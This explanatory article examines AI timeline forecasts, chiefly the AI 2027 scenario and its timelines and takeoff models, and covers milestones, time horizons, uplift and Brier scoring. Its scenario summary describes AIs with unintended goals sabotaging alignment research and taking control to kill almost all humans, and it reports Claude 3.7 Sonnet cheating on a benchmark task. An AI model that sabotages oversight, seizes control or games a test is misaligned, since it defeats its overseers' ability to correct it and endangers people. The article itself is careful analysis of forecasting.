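# How reliable are forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive, and whether alignment will be ready?

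## What do these forecasts predict, and how can they be scored?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually matching or exceeding the best people in some field. Researchers, professional forecasters and heads of AI companies all publish such estimates. The main case here is *AI 2027*, a dated story of how events could unfold, which a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The forecasters have since revised their dates several times. In the November 2026 revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027. They add that companies "are not on track to align" it.

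That claim joins two events, an AI system reaching a certain level of ability and alignment becoming good enough for that system, and each needs its own evidence. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. People can agree about one event and differ about the other. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, put the chance of such a research AI in 2027 somewhat under 50%, so he disagrees with the AI Futures Project about the date. But he also wrote that he had seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it that year.

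Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the system arrives by the end of 2027, and a 30% chance that alignment methods will be ready for it by then. If the two events are independent, the chance of arrival without readiness is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. But they may well not be independent. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Brendan Halstead thinks it plausible that poor alignment will hold back the automation of coding. In that case, slow progress on alignment would delay the capability too, and the 42% would be too high.

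### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do almost everything, but people define it in so many ways that a date for it is hard to interpret. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore mostly drops the term and uses a sequence of narrower milestones.

The least demanding milestone is the automated coder (AC), which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI 2027 used a more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder (SC). Its *Takeoff Forecast* describes this as a system that does the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies.

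The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can do all AI research, making human researchers unnecessary for that work. Besides coding ability, it needs what the forecasters call research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The April 2025 definition required superhuman speed and large numbers of copies. The AI Futures Project explains that under the December 2025 definition, a SAR only has to match the productivity of a company's best researchers. SAR dates forecast under the two definitions therefore refer to different events.

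The AI Futures Project defines top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as AI that matches or beats the top human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. A system passes the test if, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at the same time. Superintelligence (ASI) is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

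All these tests are thought experiments about placing a future system in the present day. Nobody can run them exactly, so even after a milestone is reached, people may disagree about which month it happened.

Two people can give very different years because they are dating different milestones. If one expects the automated coder in 2029 and the other expects superintelligence in 2034, they may hold the same view of the whole sequence. The wording of a milestone matters just as much. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Mowshowitz lists other events that people try to date, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome and a visible takeover by AI.

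Forecasts can also appear to disagree because they assume different conditions. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds. The November 2026 dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so somebody who expects governments to intervene could accept them and still expect a SAR much later. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project had not previously settled whether it was forecasting what would happen or what would happen at the fastest technically feasible pace. Since August 2026, it has forecast the fastest feasible pace. This makes its forecasts more informative about technology but harder to score, because a serious pause would leave the dates neither right nor wrong.

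### Where the dates come from

Forecasts of these milestones have four main sources, two of which are scenarios and quantitative models. A scenario forecast is a story with dated events that its authors offer as a plausible or most likely path, and it commits them to many details. A quantitative model turns measured trends and assumptions into a range of dates. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the values in its model have an empirical basis and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

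Surveys collect the opinions of many experts at one time, while forecasting tournaments ask participants for probabilities on questions with closing dates and score the answers afterwards. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms work similarly but update continuously. A December 2025 post reported an aggregate of them that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Individuals, often company leaders, also make predictions, and may give a year without a probability or a definition. The same post describes Anthropic and OpenAI as the most bullish companies, with dates "like 2027 and 2028".

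A single forecaster may also publish two dates for one milestone. With Eli Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. His all-things-considered forecast, which adjusts the model's output using his judgement, was mid-2032. He added the time mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model left out.

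### Median, mode and the long tail

A forecast of this kind is a probability distribution over many years, and a headline usually reports only one point from it. The table below shows a hypothetical forecast, made in January 2026, for an AI milestone.

| Period | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
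| 2029 | 11% | 48% |
| 2030 | 9% | 57% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | |

This forecaster's single most likely year for the milestone (the mode) is 2027, but they think it 77% likely that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of that year. The median, the date by which arrival has a 50% chance, falls early in 2030. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is right-skewed, meaning the milestone could arrive only a little sooner than expected but might arrive decades later. An average date can't be calculated because the forecast includes the possibility that the milestone never arrives.

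*Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 in the title because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The co-author suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with perhaps a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

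Real forecasts can have much longer tails than the invented one. Lifland's final view in December 2025 gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. In August 2026 he and two colleagues published dates for that same milestone under the same condition, which makes the differences between them real disagreements:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
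|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early ends of the three forecasts are within five months of each other, but the late ends are four decades apart. The forecasts mostly disagree about what happens if AI progress is slower than the early dates assume.

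### Time horizon, uplift and effective compute

Three measures link what AI systems can do now to the milestones.

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known series. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. It then fits a curve to the results, which shows success falling as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because a model is more reliable on shorter tasks. In the December 2025 post by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo put the recent doubling time of leading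 models' horizons at about four months, and noted that growth had been slower before 2024.

For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rates imply a 50% horizon of very roughly two to three hours on such work.

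The number depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut problems that a program can mark right or wrong, and so greatly overstate the length of job AI can handle in real research. Kokotajlo, who relies on METR's series himself, has pointed out oddities in the method. The people who set the times for the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who did the short ones, and the way the curve is fitted can give a model a *lower* horizon when it improves on some tasks.

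Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. An uplift of 1 means no help, so forecasters track the excess over 1. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a coding uplift of 2 at AI companies, a five-month doubling time for the excess, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This simple model puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

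AI can speed up individual workers more than it speeds up progress as a whole. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff, in informal polls in October, said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, after more than two months of access to the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast as before, and said the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers and partly because one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase when staff work faster. For the same reason, Lifland and his co-authors stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold means far more than making employees 1.7 times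 as productive.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a better method reaches the same ability with half the computation, a company using it has doubled its effective compute. The AI Futures Project uses effective compute as a common scale in its models, estimating how much a milestone needs and then when a company will have it. But the adjustment requires some measure of ability, and in August 2026 the project's modellers called the idea of a single number for training compute "increasingly fraught".

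### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. For example, events she gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

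The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no question, the forecast *f* is a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all questions. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

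Here are two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben, on five invented questions about the coming year.

| Question | Ada | Ben | Outcome | Ada's penalty | Ben's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will any model pass a chosen mathematics test? | 70% | 95% | Yes | 0.0900 | 0.0025 |
| Will a certain AI company double its revenue? | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.0900 | 0.0100 |
| Will a certain country ban large training runs? | 20% | 5% | No | 0.0400 | 0.0025 |
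| Will a new largest data centre open? | 80% | 95% | Yes | 0.0400 | 0.0025 |
| Will the 80% time horizon pass one month? | 60% | 95% | No | 0.3600 | 0.9025 |
| **Brier score** | | | | **0.124** | **0.184** |

Ada and Ben leaned the same way on all five questions, and both were wrong once. Ben had the smaller penalty on four of the questions, but Ada scores better overall because Ben was nearly certain of something that did not happen. Ada also does better on a rough check of calibration. Ada's probabilities add up to 3.0 expected yeses and Ben's to 3.8, and the actual number was three.

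But five questions are too few to show reliably who forecasts better. If the time horizon had passed one month, Ada would have scored 0.084 and Ben 0.004, and Ben would look like the far better forecaster.

### Scoring a date before it arrives

The arrival of a SAR would be a single event, which is an even smaller sample. If it arrives in 2027, a forecaster who gave that year 60% deserves a little over three times as much credit as one who gave it 18%. But one success cannot show whether the forecaster has good judgement or habitually gives 60% to any exciting development. Asking separately whether a SAR will arrive by the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029 does not enlarge the sample, since a single event resolves all three questions. Scoring could also take a very long time, as Lifland's forecast leaves a 10% chance that even the automated coder comes after October 2070.

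So people score predictions about the events leading up to the milestone instead. In the August update, Kokotajlo describes a procedure in which a forecaster writes down a detailed trajectory, waits, checks whether events are roughly on track, estimates how fast they are moving compared with the trajectory, and shifts the remaining dates to match. This produces evidence within months, but the grader must choose which metrics to use and how to combine them, and the update acknowledges that the result for AI 2027 varies with those choices.

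An example from November 2026 shows that intermediate checks are useful but difficult. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model forecasts had given under 4% to AI speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times by that month. Lifland and his co-authors read METR's findings at Anthropic as implying a speed-up of that size. If they are right, the forecast's penalty is above 0.92, about as bad as Ben's miss. But the speed-up is an estimate with a wide range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

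Even many good intermediate scores would be only partial evidence about the distant dates. Predictions a few months ahead mostly test whether current trends continue, while the distant dates also depend on how those trends change later. In December 2025 Kokotajlo tried replacing his assumption of superexponential growth in time horizons, where each doubling takes less time than the one before, with plain exponential growth. With the rest of the model unchanged, the predicted arrival of the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. Two such curves can be so close early on that a forecaster could score well for a year using either. The AI Futures Project offers the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has, and says it would not confidently extend the time-horizon trend for thirty years.

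The later milestones also depend on abilities that the well-measured trends barely cover. METR has begun to test some of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, one of METR's new tasks required models to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such work requires something close to research taste, which a SAR needs and an automated coder can largely do without. An excellent record of forecasting coding benchmarks is therefore, so far, little evidence that a forecaster can predict when AI will be able to choose its own research.

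## How was AI 2027 built?

*AI 2027* covers all of these stages, from AI that speeds up coding, through AI that chooses its own research, to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI agents improve at coding through 2025 and 2026. In early 2027 the agents come close to automating coding, and China steals one of the models. OpenBrain's AIs then take over its research, each generation building a better one, and reach superintelligence around the end of the year. By then their goals differ from what the company intended, and staff have noticed signs that they may be sabotaging alignment research. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain doesn't slow down, and the AIs gradually take control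 and kill almost all humans in 2030. In the other it slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and ends up with AI that is probably aligned.

### Drafts, wargames and two endings

AI 2027 took more than a year to produce. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, Lifland recalls writing the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, who had the overall vision for the project. Larsen joined around the middle of that year. Dean worked part-time, mostly on computing power and security. Alexander, a well-known blogger, spent the least time on the project but rewrote several drafts, including the last one, to make them more engaging.

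AI 2027 was written in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing one period at a time until the story reached an ending. The writers then scrapped that draft and started again. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. This method makes each event a plausible response to the one before, but it also makes the later events depend on the earlier ones. For example, the committee's choice is hard because China is only a few months behind, and China is that close because it stole a model in February.

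More than 100 people gave feedback on the scenario, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technical side. AI 2027 also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, wargames in which people play the governments and companies involved and decide what each would do next. Over 200 people have taken part, according to SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals. The games are good for finding reactions the writers had missed, but they are weak evidence about dates because players usually accept the pace of AI progress as a premise.

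The AI 2027 team finished the racing ending first and thinks it is the more likely one. They then wrote the slowdown ending as a branch from roughly the same starting point. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted to show what success might look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They tried to write a more robust version, in which people could still succeed if aligning the AI took much longer than two or three months, but gave up because they couldn't make the necessary geopolitics believable. In the published slowdown ending, a short pause happens to be enough, and Lifland agrees that humanity gets luckier than it should expect.

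Five research supplements accompany the story. AI Futures Project's *Research* page lists the claims they are meant to support:

- **Compute:** by 2027, companies train AI with 1,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, and run hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants.
- **Timelines:** a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in 2027.
- **Takeoff:** superintelligence follows about a year later.
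- **Goals:** superhuman AIs end up with goals their developers didn't intend.
- **Security:** spies steal AI models and valuable research secrets.

Dean mostly finished the compute forecast early, and the authors wrote the story roughly around its results. The goals supplement began as a list of hypotheses, and the authors put the most likely one in the story. The timelines and takeoff supplements came later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland says the takeoff work influenced the spacing of the milestones, but that otherwise these two supplements mainly explained the authors' reasoning.

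The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's judgement in 2024. As Lifland describes it, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things apart from long tasks, which require a system to plan, notice its mistakes and change course. He thought companies had done little training on such tasks, so a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough. On every benchmark he checked, AI was also on trend to reach the maximum score by the end of 2027. Lifland was more sceptical, with a median for AGI in the mid-2030s, but METR's time-horizon results and his own work on the timelines model brought it forward to about 2031. The team had already chosen 2027 and used the models to check it.

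### What the authors claimed for it

The authors called the scenario their best guess and said they were trying to predict accurately, not to recommend it. Their modal year for AGI was 2027, but their medians were later, so they did not claim that AGI would probably arrive by the end of 2027. In November 2025 they added a note to the website to prevent misunderstandings about this.

AI 2027 also expresses more confidence in the first part of its story than in the rest, for reasons given in a passage that Manuel included when reposting the first half on the Effective Altruism Forum. Up to the end of 2026, the forecast could mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI starts to speed up AI research, which is much harder to predict. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans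 at everything. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

Lifland said that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people something to examine and disagree with. So the authors tried to write the most plausible story they could at their chosen level of detail. On the big questions, such as timing, misalignment and the government's involvement, they tried to say what they thought most likely. They knew that many of the details were improbable. For instance, the story gives the AIs one specific set of goals, and Lifland recalls putting the chance of that at perhaps 10% or 20%.

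Choosing the most likely event at every step tends to produce a scenario with too few surprises. Suppose something drastic has a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely outcome for any given month is that nothing drastic happens, so a writer who goes month by month will produce two quiet years. But the chance of at least one drastic event in 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few surprises for this reason, although any particular surprise would have been easy to criticize.

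### Extending the time horizon

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, a Harvard student and part-time METR intern, wrote the timelines supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (2025). They estimate when a leading company will have an SC, assuming no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious disruption to supply chains. They count a company as having an SC if it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

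AI 2027's first method, time-horizon extension, extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can do to estimate how long it will take to get from today's length to the length a superhuman coder (SC) would need to handle.

The starting point is 15 minutes, which METR had measured as the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model released in early 2025. The forecasters weighed several trends and chose a median doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. METR's horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024, and the doubling time on a separate coding benchmark was 2.5 months. The longer trend rests on more data, but the recent one may predict the future better.

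They disagreed much more about the horizon an SC needs. Lifland's median was 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months. At 2,000 working hours to a year, the medians are 20,000 hours and about 250 hours. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month projects at a real company could probably automate large coding projects. He then raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and because the people who set the baseline times were neither the best in the world nor familiar with the code. People new to METR's own software took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in it than people who knew it. Jurkovic noted that METR's human testers themselves scored a horizon of only about 90 minutes, and reasoned that an AI with a one-month horizon would be so far beyond them that it could already automate much of AI research.

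The last choice is whether the doubling time stays the same. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it does (exponential growth), 45% that it gets shorter (superexponential growth) and 10% that it gets longer. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The reasons to expect a shorter doubling time were the recent acceleration and an intuition that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

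In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* and each later one is a fraction *a* shorter, then *n* doublings take

*T* + *T*(1 − *a*) + *T*(1 − *a*)² + … + *T*(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *T*(1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ) / *a*

Jurkovic's requirement, for example, means going from 15 minutes to 250 hours, a 1,000-fold increase, or almost exactly ten doublings. With *T* = 4.5 months and *a* = 0.1, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the tenth only 1.7. The total is 4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1, or about 29 months. If growth starts in March 2025, the AI would reach the required horizon in August 2027. With a constant doubling time, it would take 45 months, until December 2028.

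The table gives the same calculation for both forecasters. For doublings that get 10% longer, *a* is −0.1.

| Doublings | Jurkovic (250 hours, 10 doublings) | Lifland (20,000 hours, 16.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Each 10% shorter | 29 months: August 2027 | 37 months: April 2028 |
| All the same length | 45 months: December 2028 | 73 months: April 2031 |
| Each 10% longer | 72 months: March 2031 | 168 months: March 2039 |

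Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference adds more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but less than eight months if doublings shrink, because the total approaches *T*/*a*, here 45 months, as *n* grows. On these settings, the AI would reach any horizon, even an infinite one, by December 2028. So if growth is superexponential, the forecast depends almost entirely on *T* and *a*, and very little on how capable an SC has to be.

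The supplement offers little support for the value of *a*. Lifland told AXRP that the process for the original model was crude, and that they used a factor of 0.9 per doubling because it seemed "roughly reasonable". The original model also included no uncertainty about this 10% reduction. His main argument for superexponential growth is that an AI better than people at every task, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Even if he's right, this doesn't show that doubling times must start shrinking soon. A footnote to the 2025 supplement makes nearly the same point and expresses doubt that horizons, as METR measures them, would ever become infinite.

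The forecasters then made two small adjustments. They added a median of 4 months because METR's horizon measures whether an AI can do a task, but an SC must also be very fast and cheap. They subtracted 1.2 months because companies may have better models internally than they have released.

The larger adjustment is for AI speeding up its own development. Lifland's median estimate was that an SC would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast as they would with only human researchers, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. This speedup builds gradually as AI approaches the SC milestone, and they intended the amount above 1 to grow exponentially. If the speedup is 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, it should be 1 + 0.1 × √(7.5/0.1), or about 1.87, at the halfway point. A mistake in the published code made it higher. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that better algorithms had provided half of AI progress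 and more computing power the other half, so a speedup of 8.5 makes overall progress about 4.75 times as fast if computing power keeps growing at its old rate.

They put all of this into a simulation, which drew random values from their ranges thousands of times. Lifland's median was August 2027, earlier than any date in his column above. Those hand calculations mainly leave out the research uplift.

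### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put significantly more weight on the second method. It involves listing the differences between tests and real work and estimating how long AI will take to overcome each one, instead of raising the required horizon to allow for them.

It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR, such as writing training scripts and making code run faster. People who spent eight hours on a task had a median score of 0.66, and the best AI in early 2025 scored roughly 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, about the level of the best human. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores over time, guessing that it would level off at around 2. The curve reaches 1.5 in 2026. They left out two of the seven tasks because an AI could succeed at one by luck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on the other.

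An AI that saturates RE-Bench can do only fairly small, self-contained jobs with an automatic score to guide it. Seven further steps lead from there to an SC. Each step keeps the requirements of the previous ones and adds another, so their times can be added. The table gives the forecasters' medians in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The third column combines the forecasts of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

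| What AI must learn after saturating RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Working in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
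| Doing all this with the speed and number of copies an SC needs | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else that is missing | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The sums are only a rough guide, because each step has a long tail, which makes the median of the total higher than the sum of the medians. Lifland's 80% range for the first step, for example, is 2 to 144 months. The simulation draws a random length for each step, adds the lengths up, and works through the total faster as AI helps more with research. It also halves the growth rate of computing power from 2029, because investment can't keep rising so quickly, and similarly slows growth in the number of human researchers from about 2028.

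The first step is another time-horizon calculation. The forecasters thought that an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% time horizon of about 2.5 hours, and that it would need a horizon of a few weeks. Reaching that takes about five doublings, at a median of roughly three months each. The other step with reasonable data is speed and cost, for which they could use measurements of how quickly the price of a given level of AI performance had been falling.

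The remaining steps are much closer to guesses. For the third step, Lifland estimated that removing RE-Bench's automatic feedback would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real research is even harder to check, and then by 10% to 50%, because an AI that had completed the earlier steps would already have learned much of what it needed. He used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the three ranges, and kept the result of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right to him. He wrote that he might be underestimating this step, since he had repeatedly seen AI improve quickly on tasks that are easy to check but affect real work less than he expected.

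FutureSearch's forecasters were more pessimistic about the same step. They doubted that AI would soon be able to plan as well as people when feedback is hard to get, and pointed out that AI agents in RE-Bench had checked their scores about ten times as often as human experts. Most of the gap between their total and Lifland's comes from the steps for which nobody had much evidence: this one, large codebases and the allowance for anything else.

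Here are the resulting dates for the SC, with 80% ranges. The last row contains the all-things-considered forecasts.

| Forecast (April 2025) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

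In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than all three final medians. The forecasters could still call 2027 one of the most likely years because their distributions were skewed. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that FutureSearch's forecasters added about a year to their model's result because governments might intervene, leading companies might stumble, and those companies might not make a superhuman coder their top priority. According to the AI Futures Project, the model that replaced both methods in December 2025 moved the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later.

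### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The takeoff model, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, assumes that the SC arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and estimates how long it then takes to reach superintelligence (ASI). It adds the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) as a milestone between the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and ASI. A SIAR is vastly better than the best human at AI research, but not necessarily at everything else.

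For each gap between milestones, AI 2027 first estimates how long the company's human researchers would take to cross it without help from AI or extra computing power for training. It then divides that time by the uplift, which is how many times faster the company improves its algorithms with AI's help. It estimates an uplift of 5 from a superhuman coder (SC) and 25 from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). If humans would need four years to get from SC to SAR, the gap would take about ten months at an uplift of 5 and about two months at 25. The uplift rises from 5 to 25 along the way, so the estimate falls between those two figures.

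The authors make the rise exponential. If humans alone need a time *H*, and the uplift goes from *u* to *v* as the work proceeds, the calendar time is

*H* × (1/*u* − 1/*v*) / ln(*v*/*u*)

For the first gap this gives 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.61, which is about 0.4 years.

| Gap | Human-only time (median and 80% range) | Uplift, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years (1.5 to 10), or none at all (15% chance) | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
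| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

On these figures, 118 years of human research fit into about ten months. The AI 2027 team's simulation, which also includes the spread in the human-only times, gave median dates of July 2027 for the SAR, November 2027 for the SIAR and April 2028 for ASI. AI 2027 itself has ASI arriving in December 2027, because the team kept adjusting the model after fixing the story's dates. The team considered the story's dates nearly as plausible as the simulation's medians, given that the 80% range for ASI ran from June 2027 to after 2100. FutureSearch's forecasters expected a slower takeoff, with medians of about six months for the first gap and a year for the second.

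The human-only times are judgements. For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered several cases. The first SC might already be a SAR, it might need new kinds of training, or researchers might have to solve a new scientific problem. They gave each case a probability and a number of years, and the overall estimate was roughly four years.

The 19-year figure assumes diminishing returns, with every doubling of total research effort improving AI's research ability by the same factor. AI 2027 estimates that it would take 10 years' worth of human research to create an AI as good as a typical researcher at the company, and 5 more to create a SAR. That increases the total effort by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The jump from SAR to SIAR is twice as big by definition, so the effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 years to almost 34, a difference of 19 years. If the step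 from typical researcher to SAR took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years.

The uplifts have a little more evidence behind them, though much of it is informal. For the SC, the authors reasoned that coding would become about 100 times faster, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run. They estimated how much a company could gain by, for example, putting all its computing power behind one project at a time, running smaller experiments and catching bugs early. Multiplying these together gave 5.8, which they reduced to 5 and described as just a guess. (In the timelines supplement, Lifland's median for the same quantity is 8.5.)

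AI 2027 used three methods to estimate the SAR's uplift. The first multiplied a list of possible gains, as AI 2027 had done for the SC. This gave 417, which felt too high, so AI 2027 relied on the other two methods.

The second method started with a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the computing power. The authors lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power (their formula gives 26%). Researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought, so they would make progress about 7 times as fast. The authors multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best one. The 2.5 came from asking eight friends who had worked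 at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everybody there were as good as the best person rather than the median one. The authors then reduced the total speedup to 26 times because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots.

The third method used a survey that asked five current or former employees of AI companies almost the same question directly. The employees thought progress would be about 5 times as fast. AI 2027 doubled this, because the survey covered all AI progress and not only algorithms, then multiplied it by the same 2.5 to get 24. Its authors were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both answers use the 2.5 from the eight friends and each has a 90% range that spans more than a factor of 15.

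The last two uplifts extrapolate beyond anything people have observed. The eight friends had also estimated that the best researchers' taste alone would make progress 3.25 times as fast as the median researcher's. A SIAR is two such jumps above a SAR, and 3.25² is about 10, so its uplift is 250. For ASI, AI 2027 used a similar calculation and lowered the result to 2,000. The simulation treats all four uplifts as exact numbers, so its wide date range for ASI doesn't reflect any uncertainty about them. It also leaves out the extra computing power that a real company would keep adding, which would make takeoff faster.

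## Did the models behind AI 2027 justify its date?

The models supported the claim that a superhuman coder (SC) could arrive in 2027, but much more weakly than their charts and simulations suggested. Their results depended heavily on a few numbers that the forecasters had guessed, as an outside critic showed within three months of publication. By the end of 2025, the forecasters had replaced them with a model that gave much later dates.

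### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines supplement and the roughly 300 lines of code behind it. The physicist claimed no expertise in AI and left many of the individual guesses unchallenged, but thought that the model's structure was badly justified and that the supplement misdescribed parts of the code. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published, then replied publicly for himself and Kokotajlo and promised titotal $500 for finding the mistakes.

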